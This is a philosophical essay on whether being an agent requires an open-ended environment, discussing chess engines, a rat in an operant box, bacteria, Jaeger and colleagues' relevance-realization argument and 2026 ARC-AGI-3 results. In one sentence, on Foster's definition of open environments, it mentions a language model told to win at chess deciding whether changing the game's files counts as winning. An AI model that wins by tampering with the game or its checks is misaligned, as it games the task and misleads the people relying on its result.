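If an environment is open-ended whenever it has too many states to list, chess easily qualifies. *Learning to Play* gives a common but rather high approximation of 10<sup>47</sup> positions. In *John's Chess Playground*, Tromp estimates that there are about 4.8 × 10<sup>44</sup> legal positions, and gives a short program showing that there can't be more than about 4.5 × 10<sup>46</sup>. Posting as johntromp in *On the number of chess positions*, Tromp explains that the estimate comes from a random sample of a million candidate positions, of which 56,011 were legal. Its margin of error is under 1 per cent.

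There are far more games than positions, because players can reach the same position by many routes. Claude Shannon's figure of 10<sup>120</sup> games covers only those of ordinary length, about 40 moves by each player. Labelle, in *The longest possible chess game*, estimates that the total number of possible games lies between 10<sup>29241</sup> and 10<sup>34082</sup>.

This number became finite only on 1 July 2014, when a new rule made a game end automatically in a draw once each player has made 75 moves without anyone moving a pawn or capturing a piece. To make a game last as long as possible, the players can shuffle their pieces until the limit is close, then move a pawn or capture something to restart the count. The sixteen pawns can make 96 moves between them and there are 30 pieces to capture, which makes 126 restarts. But pawns that face each other can't all get past without capturing,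 so eight of the pawn moves must also be captures, leaving 118 restarts. Each restart can end a stretch of up to 150 single moves, counting both sides. Yim (2026), in *The maximum length of a chess game under the 2023 FIDE Laws*, proves that the players must also lose at least three single moves by switching which side restarts the count. The longest possible game therefore has 118 × 150 − 3 = 17,697 single moves. Labelle calculates that it could take more than six days at a standard tournament speed.

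Before 2014 a player had to claim such a draw, so a game could go on forever if neither player did, and the number of possible games was infinite. But the rules already fixed every position and every legal move, so chess was as closed then as it is now. It would be strange if the rule change had affected whether the players were agents.

A closed game can still be inexhaustible for the people who play it. Checkers (English draughts) has about 5 × 10<sup>20</sup> positions, according to *An Upper Bound on the Complexity of Tablut* (2021). Jonathan Schaeffer's team worked from 1989 to 2007 to prove that perfect play from the starting position leads to a draw. People can still win and lose because they make mistakes, according to My Modern Met's *Here's What a Perfect Game of Checkers Looks Like, According to Researchers*. Chess has roughly 10<sup>24</sup> times as many positions, and nobody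 has solved it.

Chess keeps surprising human players because their time and memory are limited, although the rules have always allowed every position they meet. Defector's *Javokhir Sindarov Is Putting The Pressure On Gukesh Dommaraju* (2026) describes how players spend months preparing lines of play, most of which they will never use. Engines have also found defences for Black in openings that players once thought unplayable, according to Hindustan Times' *Black is OK. White has a problem* (2026). Yet in the fifth game of the 2026 world championship match, Javokhir Sindarov reached a fresh position that Gukesh Dommaraju hadn't been able to study in depth.

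### Unknown rules and changing opponents

Whether an environment's rules are unknown depends on the player. Chess was at first open-ended in this sense for MuZero, which had to learn how the game works, but not for AlphaZero, which started with the rules. This openness disappears as the player learns the rules, so if an agent needed an environment with unknown rules, MuZero would have stopped being an agent by learning the game well.

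The rules of chess change occasionally, as they did in 2014, but not during a game. Opponents change much more. Carlsen played Lazavik differently in Paris because of what had happened online, and AlphaZero's opponent improved with every round of self-play. A copy of Stockfish that no longer learns is about as fixed as the rules. Chess can therefore be open or closed in this sense, depending on the opponent.

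### Novelty that an observer can learn from

The most exact definition of open-endedness comes from Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*. They consider a system that produces a series of things, such as aircraft designs, research papers or successive versions of a chess engine. An observer studies the first *t* of these and tries to predict a later one, number *T*. The observer's error is ℓ(*t*, *T*), and E stands for its average over any randomness in the system. The system is open-ended for that observer if it meets two conditions:

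- **Novelty:** for every *t* and every *T* > *t*, there is a later *T*′ with E[ℓ(*t*, *T*′)] > E[ℓ(*t*, *T*)].
- **Learnability:** whenever *t* < *t*′ < *T*, E[ℓ(*t*′, *T*)] < E[ℓ(*t*, *T*)].

In an open-ended series, there is always a later item that is harder to predict (novelty), but studying more of the series makes later items easier to predict (learnability). Suppose a grandmaster has studied the first 10 versions of an engine. She wrongly predicts 40 per cent of version 20's moves and 50 per cent of version 30's, as novelty requires. After studying 15 versions, she gets only 35 per cent of version 20's moves wrong, as learnability requires. A program that plays random legal moves would fail the novelty condition, because once she knows that its moves are random, later versions are no harder to predict than earlier ones. If someone replaced the engine every week with an unrelated program,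 the series would fail the learnability condition, because studying the old programs would not help her predict the next one.

Hughes and colleagues count self-play as open-ended. Their first example is the Go program AlphaGo, and they place self-play in chess in the same class. Successive versions of AlphaGo found winning moves that professionals would seldom have considered. People could improve by studying these moves, but AlphaGo kept finding new ones that beat even players who had studied the earlier ones.

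Whether a system counts as open-ended depends on the observer. An oracle that already knew perfect play would never find a new version novel. An average player would eventually stop learning anything, because the play would become too strange to imitate. It also depends on how long the observer watches. Hughes and colleagues describe AdA, an agent that DeepMind trained on tasks in a simulated world with 25 billion possible variants. Its new abilities began to level off after about a month, so they call it open-ended only over that period. Chess must have a similar limit for an engine that always plays the same move in the same situation. Such an engine can assign moves to situations in only finitely many ways, so an observer's error can't keep rising for ever.

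Hughes and colleagues, however, apply the term "open-ended" to the series of players, not to the game. They say that a game's rules make it feasible to search for novelty that people can learn from. They also say that the language models of the time, which were trained on fixed collections of data, were not open-ended for any observer able to model that data, though retraining or new context might change this. A system that only plays Go can therefore meet their definition while one that deals with nearly every subject fails it. Their definition gives no reason to think that an agent needs an open-ended environment, since some of their best examples come from closed ones.

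### Uses that nobody could list

The biologist Stuart Kauffman has a more radical idea of openness. In *Beyond Reductionism Twice* (2013), he begins with seven balls on a billiard table. Once we know the table's size and shape, we can describe every position and momentum the balls could have, even if we can't predict where they will go. He then asks us to name all the uses of a screwdriver. We can turn a screw with it, open a tin of paint, wedge a door, or tie it to a stick to make a fishing spear and rent that out for 5 per cent of the catch. Kauffman argues that the uses are indefinite in number and have no natural order, so no algorithm could list them.

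This conclusion is hasty. A computer could print every possible English sentence in order of length, and the list would eventually include a description of every use that anyone could describe in English. But the list wouldn't help anyone tell which sentences described real uses. Kauffman's point is more plausible as a claim about the problem of identifying those real uses. A screwdriver's uses depend on what else is around and what somebody wants, and neither is fixed in advance.

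The philosopher Denis Walsh calls such possibilities affordances. *Naturalizing relevance realization*, which builds on Walsh's work, defines affordances as what an environment offers an agent with a goal, including obstacles as well as opportunities. An open door lets you walk through, and a rising concentration of sugar lets a bacterium find food. The same object can offer different things to different agents, or to the same agent at different times.

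We can also define this kind of openness by a growing set of possibilities. *The use of knowledge in open-ended systems* (2024) calls a person's possibilities open-ended if the set at the next moment contains something that the present set lacks:

*P*<sub>*t*+1</sub> \ *P*<sub>*t*</sub> ≠ ∅.

Here *P*<sub>*t*</sub> contains only what that person can consider at time *t*. By this definition, chess is open-ended for a beginner who has just discovered the fork, in which one piece attacks two others at once. If *P* contained everything the rules permit, it would never grow, because the fork was legal before she thought of it. Kauffman wants that kind of set to grow as well.

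The uses of a rook are easy to list for an engine that can only output moves. Apart from castling, the rook can move to at most 14 squares from any position, and it can serve as a decoy or shield another piece only through moves the rules allow. A person playing at a wooden board can also use the rook to hold down papers, lend it to a neighbour who has lost one, or throw it at her opponent, so the room she plays in is open-ended in a way the game isn't.

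Testing whether a machine can cope with this kind of openness is difficult because a test needs answers that somebody can check. *CreativityBench* (2026) tests AI agents on finding new purposes for objects. It had a model write exactly six uses for a part of an object, one normal and five for increasingly severe emergencies, but an agent could discover a use that isn't on that list.

### Acting without a model of the task

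In October 2026, Foster proposed calling an environment open if the agent must interpret observations and tools described in ordinary terms, without a complete model of its task that specifies what matters or what each action will do. Unpredictability isn't enough, because every network of computers is unpredictable. The definition is close to decision theorists' contrast between small worlds, where someone can list the options and outcomes, and large worlds, where nobody can.

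A classical planner searches within a model of its environment that engineers have already written. An agent in an open environment has to work out that model as it acts, including which observations are relevant and whether it can reverse an action. By this definition, Stockfish's environment is closed because the program has the complete rules and only needs to search. A language model that must win a chess game using an unfamiliar computer is in an open environment because it has to work out what the files do and whether changing them counts as winning.

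Chess therefore gets different scores for different players:

| Sense of "open-ended" | For a program that can only output moves | For a person at a board |
|---|---|---|
| Too many states to list | Open, though the number is finite | Open, though the number is finite |
| Unknown rules | Open to MuZero at first, closed to AlphaZero | Closed once she has learned them |
| Changing rules or players | Rules fixed during a game; opponents may change | Rules fixed during a game; opponents may change |
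| Learnable novelty | Open for a time in self-play | Open for a long time, as she learns from engines and opponents |
| Uses nobody could list | Closed | Closed on the board, open around it |
| No complete model of the task | Closed to a program with the rules | Closed for the rules, open for most of what surrounds a game |

### A rat, a maze and a prisoner

An agent in an environment that is closed in one of these senses would refute the claim that every agent needs openness in that sense. A rat in an operant chamber, the small box that psychologists use to study learning, is a good candidate. Suppose the box contains a light, a lever and a food dispenser. The rat gets a pellet if it presses the lever while the light is on, and otherwise it gets nothing. The experimenter could write the whole arrangement on a card. The rule never changes, so after enough trials the rat has learned it and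 nothing in the box surprises it any more.

A month later, the rat still presses the lever when it is hungry and stops when it has eaten enough. If it was an agent on the first day, when it didn't know the rule and the pellets were new, it is hard to explain why it would no longer be one. So an agent doesn't need an environment with a vast number of states, unknown or changing rules, a supply of novelty, or a task it has to interpret for itself.

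Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, simulate an agent in an even smaller world, a T-shaped maze where it can go left, right or down. Cheese lies on one side and an electric shock on the other, with either arrangement equally likely, and a cue at the bottom shows which is which. Going left or right is final. They measure the agent's control by its empowerment, the largest amount of information that its choice of action can carry about what it will observe next. When each distinguishable action leads to its own observations, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of such actions.

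At the start, left and right offer the same even chance of cheese or shock, so the agent has two distinguishable options and log<sub>2</sub> 2 = 1 bit of empowerment. If it goes straight to one side, nothing it does afterwards makes any difference, so its empowerment falls to log<sub>2</sub> 1 = 0. If it visits the cue first, it knows what each of its three actions will bring, and its empowerment rises to log<sub>2</sub> 3, about 1.58 bits. Wilson and colleagues describe 0, 1 and 1.58 bits as low, intermediate and high agency, so all three levels occur in the same small maze.

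But empowerment measures how much scope a situation gives an agent, not whether it contains one. A chess player with 30 legal moves has log<sub>2</sub> 30, or about 4.9, bits of empowerment if her next observation is the position straight after her move. If her king is in check and she has only one legal reply, she has 0 bits, but she is no less of an agent than she was on her last turn. The maze is still a useful example of a closed world in which learning something improves the next choice.

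The claim about unlistable uses is harder to test with a real rat, because it can gnaw the lever or sleep on it. An easier test is an imaginary prisoner whose only contact with the world is a chessboard. She can see the position and name her next move, and nothing else she does has any effect. She can still think about her moves, try to win, or lose on purpose to end a dull game. She is plainly an agent, although the environment she can act on is as closed as Stockfish's.

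She learned to think in an open world and would know what to do with a spoon if she had one. But these are facts about her history and abilities, and the requirement was about the environment she is in.

### The bacterium's environment

If "environment" means everything physically around a system, every physical system meets the requirement. A defender of the requirement could also say, using this definition, that the prisoner's environment is open-ended because her cell is full of things with more uses than anyone could list, whether or not she can reach them. But a chess computer's environment would then be open-ended too, since someone could use the laptop as a doorstop.

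If "environment" means only what a system can sense and affect, the requirement excludes chess engines, but it probably excludes bacteria too. A bacterium detects a limited range of chemicals and other conditions and has a limited stock of responses, such as swimming towards sugar. Kauffman's examples of new uses in bacteria don't show otherwise, because they concern a lineage over generations rather than an individual bacterium. He imagines that a molecular part of a cell turns out to be good for something new, and that natural selection preserves the change.

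Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman (2022) argue, conversely, in *How Organisms Come to Know the World* that evolution can be truly open-ended only if organisms are agents. Even if they are right, it doesn't follow that organisms can be agents only in open-ended environments, just as a forest's need for trees doesn't mean that a tree needs a forest.

We can make the bacterium's surroundings simpler still by putting it in a liquid where the concentration of sugar is the same everywhere. Swimming can't improve its position there, so it has no opportunity to act. But if it would turn towards more sugar as soon as someone added a drop, it still has the ability to act, much as a gliding bird does between adjustments.

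### A thermostat in the kitchen

We can also reverse the test by putting something simple in an open world. Suppose we move a thermostat that controls a heater from a sealed laboratory box to a family kitchen. Children leave the door open, someone boils pasta, and the dog lies down against the sensor. Nobody could list in advance everything that might affect the temperature there, but the thermostat still does exactly what it did in the box.

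This is a serious problem for the second thesis, which defines an agent as something that shows goal-directed behaviour in an open-ended environment. If the thermostat is goal-directed, the thesis implies that it became an agent when an engineer carried it into the kitchen, and would stop being one if she carried it back. But if it isn't goal-directed, that is enough to explain why it isn't an agent, whatever its environment.

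Foster discusses more sophisticated devices of this sort, such as an automated trading system that pursues profit in an open market and a Kubernetes operator, a program that keeps other software running in a specified state and may work for months without help. Foster denies that the operator is an agent because people fixed its rule for responding to problems before it started running. Foster's verdict depends on how a system arrives at its courses of action. Foster describes a continuum from a fixed procedure, through a rule with adjustable settings and a planner, to a system that generates new kinds of plan as it goes. Stockfish would be a planner on this scale, and moving it to a busier computer wouldn't change that.

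### Being able to cope

The requirement is more convincing if it means that an agent must be able to cope with an open-ended environment, whether or not it is in one. The prisoner has this ability and the thermostat doesn't, wherever they are.

But we need a standard for what counts as coping. Wilson and colleagues give the example of a robot that works by itself on an orderly factory floor but can't manage in a chaotic public space. Animals have limits too. People have bred the domestic silk moth for so long that it can't fly and depends on them to survive, yet a male still walks towards the scent of a female. A grandmaster who copes with almost anything in a city might die within a week in the Arctic.

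A low standard of improvisation doesn't exclude chess engines. A bacterium can find sugar in an arrangement of obstacles that no bacterium has met before, and Stockfish can find a win in a position that no player has met before. Both deal with new situations using a fixed range of responses. A high standard, such as seeing that a screwdriver could become a spear, excludes Stockfish, but also the bacterium and the silk moth. Ball (2023), in *Organisms as Agents of Evolution*, writes that only living agents seem capable of fairly open-ended, improvised behaviour directed at goals. But it is hard to find a standard of improvisation that every bacterium meets and no chess engine does, unless we add another criterion, such as self-maintenance.

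The result also depends on what "open-ended" means. Chess engines cope very well with more positions than anyone could list, MuZero coped with rules it had to discover, and AlphaZero coped with an opponent that kept improving. Only the claims about uses that can't be listed and models that are missing count clearly against these programs.

### Why agency evolved

Agency and a demanding environment may still be closely connected. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith proposed such a connection for the mind in *Complexity and the Function of Mind in Nature* (1996). According to his environmental complexity thesis, the function of cognition is to help an agent deal with a complex environment, where "complex" means varied. This explains why thinking might have evolved.

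Variety in an environment can make flexible behaviour worthwhile. Suppose a pond creature's food is near the surface on 60 per cent of days and near the bottom on the rest. A creature that always goes to the surface gets an average of 0.6 meals a day. Another follows a smell that leads it to the right place 90 per cent of the time, but growing and running the sense organ uses up the energy from a tenth of a meal each day. It gains 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 meals a day, so natural selection favours it. In a pond where the food is always near the surface, the first creature gets 1 meal a day, and the second gains at most 0.9, even with a perfect sense of smell.

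The pond needs only two possible states for this to work, and both could be listed in advance. Variety can therefore explain why flexible behaviour evolved, even if the environment doesn't offer endless novelty or uses that are impossible to list.

Explaining how something evolved is also different from explaining what it is. Thick fur probably evolved because of cold winters, but a polar bear in a warm zoo still has thick fur. Similarly, if bacteria were kept in a uniform liquid for thousands of generations, their descendants might lose the ability to swim towards food, since it would no longer be worth the energy, but the first generation would still have it. Butlin holds that history is part of what makes a system an agent, but the learning Butlin requires can take place in a closed environment, as AlphaZero's did.

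### What is left of the requirement

Every version of the claim that an agent must *be in* an open-ended environment fails on these cases. The rat is a counterexample under most senses of the phrase. If "open-ended" means that uses can't be listed, the claim either rules out nothing or rules out the prisoner and probably the bacterium.

Agency does require something much weaker than an open-ended environment. Goal-directed behaviour persists despite disturbances, so the system's surroundings must be able to vary and its behaviour must be able to affect what happens. *What does it mean to be an agent?*, which also draws on Walsh, describes agency in similar terms, as an observable capacity to pursue goals by responding to conditions outside and inside the system. This description doesn't require the conditions to be impossible to list, and a chess opponent creates a new one with every move.

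The ability to work in an environment without a complete model of it marks out one important kind of agent. People have this ability to a high degree. Foster's definition picks out software that has some of it, and excludes Stockfish for a good reason. But anyone who required this ability of all agents would have to explain why a silk moth walking towards a scent isn't acting.

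## The argument that only beings in an open world can be agents

Counterexamples such as the prisoner at her chessboard don't address the best argument for requiring an open world, which concerns what an agent has to do before it can act at all. The biologist Johannes Jaeger and four colleagues, including the cognitive scientist John Vervaeke and the philosopher Denis Walsh, put it forward in 2024 in *Naturalizing relevance realization*. "Relevance realization" is their term for working out which of the countless features of a situation matter. In numbered steps, the argument is:

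1. An agent must work out what is relevant in its situation before it can solve any problem there.
2. Things can be relevant only to a being with goals of its own, and such goals come from having a life that it could lose.
3. Algorithms exist only in small worlds, where every problem already has an exact definition.
4. Nobody can completely formalise the process of working out what is relevant in a large world, so no algorithm can fully carry it out.
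5. Therefore, only organisms are agents.

The argument excludes machines for two reasons: they have no life to lose, so nothing matters to them, and they run algorithms, which can't deal with a world that nobody has defined in advance. Either reason could be good even if the other is not.

### Small and large worlds

The statistician Leonard Savage introduced the term "small world" in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). He contrasted it with a "grand world", which later authors call a "large world". In his best-known example, you have broken five good eggs into a bowl to make an omelette, and the sixth egg may be rotten.

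| What you do with the sixth egg | If it is good | If it is rotten |
|---|---|---|
| Break it into the bowl | Six-egg omelette | No omelette, and five good eggs wasted |
| Break it into a saucer first | Six-egg omelette, and a saucer to wash | Five-egg omelette, and a saucer to wash |
| Throw it away | Five-egg omelette, and one good egg wasted | Five-egg omelette |

This is a small world because the table contains everything that matters. If you know how likely the egg is to be rotten and how much you dislike washing up, you can calculate what to do. In a real kitchen, a guest may turn out to be allergic to eggs, or the gas may run out, and you can't list every such possibility in a table. Savage didn't think anyone could live by planning for every possibility, and said it was beyond our power even to play a game of chess that way.

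For Savage, chess is too large to plan completely. But Jaeger and colleagues call a world small if it has a predefined formal structure, so by their definition chess is small however many positions it has. This difference matters for their claim that algorithms never encounter the problem of relevance, which is true in chess only in one sense. Stockfish can't follow every line to the end of a game, so it has to select which lines to examine. However, it never has to decide what kinds of thing to consider, because the rules specify that only pieces, squares and moves count.

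Jaeger and colleagues also hold that the world is large for us "precisely because we are fragile and limited living beings". On this view the prisoner is not a counterexample, because she is still a limited living being and her world is still large in the cell. But then an open world follows from what sort of being the agent is, and is not a further condition on its surroundings. Whether a machine could be that sort of being depends on the argument's other premises.

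### Dreyfus at the chessboard

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus made an early version of this argument in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), partly by comparing chess programs with chess players. The programs worked through possible continuations, whereas a human player would first notice that a rook was undefended and then calculate ways to exploit it. Dreyfus thought the player's background awareness of the whole board drew her attention to the rook, so she didn't have to check and dismiss everything else.

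Chess turned out to be a poor example. Dreyfus lost to the program MacHack in 1967, and Deep Blue later beat the world champion mostly by searching continuations much faster. AlphaZero, though, has something like the ability Dreyfus described, since its network picks out promising moves before the search examines them.

Dreyfus's later criticism is closer to the 2024 argument. Around 1970 researchers began to write programs for "micro-worlds", such as the simulated table on which Terry Winograd's program could move coloured blocks and discuss them. They hoped to extend these domains and join them until they covered everyday life. Dreyfus replied that a micro-world isn't a small piece of our world. We understand blocks as toys that someone can own, lend or trip over, and each of these ideas depends on many other human purposes and practices, so we can't add them to the program one at a time.

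The related frame problem began as a technical difficulty that John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described in 1969. A program that reasons in logic needs to be told what an action leaves unchanged as well as what it changes. In chess this takes one rule with a few exceptions. When a bishop moves, for example, every other piece stays where it is unless the bishop captures it. In a kitchen, moving a cup also moves the coffee inside it but not the table underneath, and there are too many such facts to write them all down.

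Philosophers widened this into the question of how anyone ignores what is irrelevant without considering it first. The Psychology of Technology Institute's *Our Frame Problem* gives the example of someone making coffee, to whom it never occurs that an evil genius might have poisoned it. A robot that had to rule out every such possibility by logic would never finish making the coffee.

### How goals, actions and affordances affect one another

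Jaeger and colleagues say that organisms manage this without any mysterious force, through continual adjustment between their goals, their repertoire of actions, and their affordances, which are what their surroundings offer them. An organism's goals determine what counts as an opportunity or an obstacle, and the opportunities it perceives influence which goal it pursues. When it acts, its situation changes, and its goals may change too.

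A bacterium may find sugar and poison in the same place, so approaching serves one of its goals and leaving serves another. When it swims in one direction, it commits for the moment to one goal, one action and one affordance. In its new position it senses a different mixture, and the process starts again. More complex organisms can also learn new actions and acquire new goals.

In chess, too, a player who wants to attack sees an open file as an opportunity for her rook. Her opponent defends but leaves a pawn weak, so she gives up the attack and goes after the pawn. An engine's moves can follow the same course. According to Jaeger and colleagues, the rules of chess contain all these possibilities from the start, whereas an organism's possibilities come into existence as it acts, and nobody could have listed them beforehand.

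The bacterium is an awkward example for this argument because, as Jaeger and colleagues say themselves, its responses are evolved habits with very little flexibility, and it can't learn. It responds to sugar because its ancestors did so and survived. So it seems to have inherited its ability to pick out what is relevant, which evolved through countless generations of trial and error. A program could acquire such an ability from its training in much the same way. To exclude the program, Jaeger and colleagues need to say why selection for survival gives a bacterium goals of its own while training doesn't give a program any. They appeal to the fact that the bacterium can lose its life.

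### Relevance without a life to lose

Jaeger and colleagues say that what is relevant to an organism depends on its goals and on how its situation helps or hinders them. This is sensible, but it applies equally well to goals that come from outside the agent. If AlphaZero has the goal of winning, an escape square for the enemy king is relevant to that goal, even though DeepMind chose the goal. Jaeger and colleagues reply that reinforcement learning involves "wanting" only metaphorically, because the target comes from outside. But a sheepdog's breeders gave it the goal of herding, and the position of a straggling sheep is still relevant to the dog.

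They also argue that a system that can't perish, or at least suffer strain or damage, has no reason to act. But suppose a woman whom nothing can kill or injure has promised to meet a friend in another town. She may lack many of our motives, but she still needs to know when the train leaves, and she can tell that the colour of the carriages doesn't matter. If such a woman could exist, vulnerability isn't what makes things relevant, although it may explain how creatures like us came to care about anything.

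Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, accepts much of this premise but rejects the conclusion that machines can't find what is relevant. He agrees that values originate in living things that have to maintain themselves, and that a language model has no values of its own. But he thinks the model avoids the frame problem by learning from human writing. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10<sup>2000</sup> possible 500-word answers, too many for any computer to evaluate. A language model instead generates plausible next words directly, using a mechanism called attention to give more weight to the earlier words that bear on them. The training text reflects its writers' sense of what mattered, and the model learns some of that sense from it.

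If Heylighen is right, a system can pick out relevant things when nothing is at stake for it. Jaeger and colleagues could answer that these things are relevant only to us. That may be so, but serving our interests rather than its own doesn't show that a model can't do the selecting. Engineers have started to use the theory of relevance realization for this purpose. *Realize What Matters* (2026) turns Vervaeke's idea that relevance depends on the task and emerges through interaction into computational principles for organising large amounts of text. Jaeger and colleagues agree that algorithms can imitate relevance realization, and would call this an imitation.

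### Is a program confined to its own rules?

The claim that algorithms exist only in small worlds is true by definition if an algorithm's "world" means the symbols it operates on. But a program connected to a camera also has surroundings. If the camera has a million pixels with 256 shades each, it can produce 256<sup>1,000,000</sup> possible pictures. The program's inputs therefore come from a predefined set that we could in principle list, but we couldn't list everything that might walk past the camera and cause those inputs.

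A bacterium also has a fixed range of inputs, since it has a limited number of receptors and each can be in only a few states. If a fixed range of inputs puts a program in a small world, it should do the same to the bacterium.

In a related mathematical model by Lewandowski and colleagues, an algorithm of limited size runs inside an environment of unlimited size, so it can never store a complete model of its surroundings. This refutes the idea that a program's world must be small enough for the program to master. But it doesn't fully answer the argument by Jaeger and colleagues, because the model's environment still follows exact rules, and they think no such rules can fully capture the real world.

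In a 2022 paper on artificial general intelligence, Roli and colleagues, including Jaeger, imagine a robot that has to open a coconut and has only an engine block, which it has been using as a paperweight. By moving about at random, it might knock the coconut against the block and find that the block is hard and sharp. But it has no way to know that "hard and sharp" is useful and that "moved to the left" isn't. If opening the coconut takes several steps, the early steps give no sign of progress, so the robot could succeed only by luck.

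This is a fair description of a robot that learns only by blind trial and error. Roli and colleagues admit that a program could find the solution if it already had the information that the block has sharp corners, that hitting breakable things against sharp corners breaks them, and that coconuts are breakable. They say this wouldn't count as discovering a new use, because the use was already implicit in that information. But a person who thinks of the engine block presumably also knows that sharp corners break things. If general knowledge like this makes a discovery too easy to count, then people seldom discover new uses either; otherwise, a program with the same information can discover them too.

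Roli and colleagues also argue that a chess program's surprising move still follows from the program and the position, and that it surprises us only because we can't calculate as far. This is correct, but human players have also only ever chosen among the legal moves. If people can create possibilities and machines can't, we won't find that difference by comparing their chess moves.

In a LessWrong discussion, *Thoughts on paper How Organisms Come to Know the World*, one commenter disputes another claim by Roli and colleagues, that an AI system's inputs entirely determine its outputs and the history of its internal organisation contributes nothing. The commenter says that this history is just memory, which language models have in their parameters and in the text of the conversation. Roli and colleagues mean more than memory, since an organism's earlier organisation physically produces its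 later organisation. But the commenter is right that inputs alone don't determine outputs, since two networks with different training can play different moves from the same position.

### What nobody can formalise

Jaeger and colleagues' main argument that relevance can't be fully formalised is an infinite regress. Suppose a program looks for the relevant facts by searching a list of candidates. Something has to determine which facts go on the list. If the program does this by another search, it needs a list of possible lists, then a list of those, and so on without end. They add that relevant things share no property that we could use to define them. Your shoe size, for example, matters in a shoe shop and almost nowhere else.

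If a person had to begin every search with another search, the regress would stop her just as it would stop a program. People don't have to do this, because they already have ways of noticing things from evolution and experience. Programs can also start from something they didn't search for, which they get from their programmers or their training.

Jaeger and colleagues say that these difficulties defeat "any limited being" who tries to construct a universal formal theory of relevance. This is plausible, and it includes human theorists. But a being can notice what is relevant without having a theory of relevance. Phones find faces with an algorithm, although nobody has written down a definition that separates all pictures of faces from all other pictures. An algorithm needs exact rules for its own steps, but it doesn't need an exact definition of what it is looking for.

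Jaeger and colleagues could reply that they only deny that an algorithm can capture relevance *completely*. They compare their claim to Gödel's theorem that a consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic leaves some truths unproved. But people don't capture relevance completely either, so this limit can't separate them from machines. People lock themselves out of their homes, and they miss checkmates because they are looking at the other side of the board.

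Support for this premise comes partly from the theoretical biologist Robert Rosen, who argued that no computer model could fully capture a system whose parts all produce one another. Matteo Mossio and colleagues showed in 2009 that a computer could simulate Rosen's model. In a footnote responding to them, Jaeger and colleagues accept that Rosen's claim about computability missed the point, but say that a simulation only repeats operations on symbols, while the parts of a cell physically build each other and none could get started alone. This is a real difference between a cell and a simulated cell, but it is less clear why it would matter for relevance, because a program that works out which chess move wins has actually worked it out, not just simulated doing so.

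López-Díaz, Sayama and Gershenson (2024), in *The Origin and Evolution of Information Handling*, make the opposite criticism. They agree that a single standard computer can't represent an organism, but object that Jaeger and colleagues ignore unconventional kinds of computing. They model an organism as a network of simple machines that exchange messages, and argue that such a network can do things no standard computer can. If so, life could still be computation. But one computer can simulate any finite network of ordinary computers, given enough time and memory, so the extra power has to come from something other than connecting the machines. López-Díaz and colleagues cite the principle that a machine can produce non-computable outputs if it receives non-computable inputs, but this doesn't explain where a bacterium would get such inputs.

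### Intelligence or agency?

Roli and colleagues argue that machines can't achieve *general intelligence*, though they allow for powerful systems with quite general abilities. The 2024 paper instead argues that machines can't be *agents*, and so does Jaeger's *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry* (2023). The first difference Jaeger lists there between organisms and algorithms is that organisms make themselves and can therefore set their own goals.

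Getting from one conclusion to the other requires a further argument. An inability to improvise is a limit on intelligence, and plenty of agents improvise poorly. The silk moth, for example, walks towards a scent but couldn't work out what to do with a coconut. A machine might also improvise brilliantly in pursuit of any goal it was given, but that wouldn't answer the objection that it had no goals of its own.

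In their 2024 paper, Jaeger and colleagues define natural agency as a capability of a *living* system to initiate actions according to its own norms. If that is what "agent" means, then only organisms are agents by definition, and no premise about relevance or open worlds is needed. To test whether relevance and open worlds matter, we have to leave out the word "living" and ask whether a machine could have norms of its own.

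However, both papers also make claims about what machines can *do*, and we can compare these with the evidence. Jaeger and colleagues say that algorithms can identify and solve only problems that the rules of their small world already contain, explicitly or implicitly. They call purely algorithmic systems that think and act like human beings a pipe dream.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 tests how well AI systems deal with unfamiliar tasks. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes the test as a set of abstract, turn-based games that come with no instructions. The player has to try things out, infer the goal, build a model of how the game works and plan a series of actions. The designers avoided language and outside knowledge, so a system can't do well by remembering facts. People could solve all the games, but the leading AI models scored under 1 per cent when the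 test came out in March 2026.

The scores then rose quickly. By the middle of the year Claude Opus 5 had reached 30.2 per cent, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. In September GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent on the standard setup and 99.9 per cent on a setup adapted to OpenAI's models. ARC Prize, which built the test, published both scores the day the model came out.

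The two setups differ in what the model can carry over from one step to the next. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* explains that in the standard setup the model keeps only the notes it chooses. The adapted setup also preserves its earlier reasoning and compresses long conversations. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* stresses that the same model gets both scores. The gap between the scores may bear on relevance in particular, since a model that chooses its own notes must judge what will matter later. But a person who forgot everything except her notes after each turn would probably do worse too, so the lower score isn't obviously the fairer one.

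ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra turned unfamiliar games into compact models, wrote their mechanics as logical rules and developed its own shorthand for them. It also used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96 per cent of the levels. How it played matters more here than its exact score, because it turned an ill-defined problem into a well-defined one, which Jaeger and colleagues say an organism must do and an algorithm can't.

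Some entries are weaker evidence. The winner of the first milestone prize for open-source systems uses a small language model that writes and runs Python code and treats each game as a programming problem (ARC Prize, 2026), so people supplied much of the framing.

Defenders of the argument can point out that every game has rules written in code, which makes it a small world by their definition even if the player doesn't know the rules. They can also distinguish inferring a goal from choosing one. ARC Prize says the games reward setting your own goals when the objective isn't clear, but the designers had already decided what would count as finishing a level.

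These are good replies to anyone who thinks the scores prove Astra is an agent, but they are a weaker defence of the claim about what algorithms can do. Jaeger and colleagues say in another footnote that a program which selects between several frames just has one larger frame, which somebody defined in advance. We could describe any success this way after the fact, including a person's, because people also choose between ways of seeing a problem with brains that evolution and upbringing have already shaped.

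### Work that nobody designed as a test

Ordinary work is a harder test because nobody has designed it to have a neat solution. Suppose a research group gives a language model some of the group's work and judges the results as it would judge an employee's. The model does the routine analysis well but overlooks the most important finding.

Jaeger and colleagues would expect this kind of failure, because picking out the important finding requires judging what is relevant. The failure would also be a problem for Heylighen, because the model would have missed what mattered here despite having learned from an enormous amount of human writing about what matters.

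But if algorithms couldn't deal with relevance at all, the model should fail at the routine analysis too. If it did some of the work well and some badly, it would be like a weak employee, who is still an agent. The model would again be pursuing goals set by somebody else, but the group's employees also do that for much of their working day.

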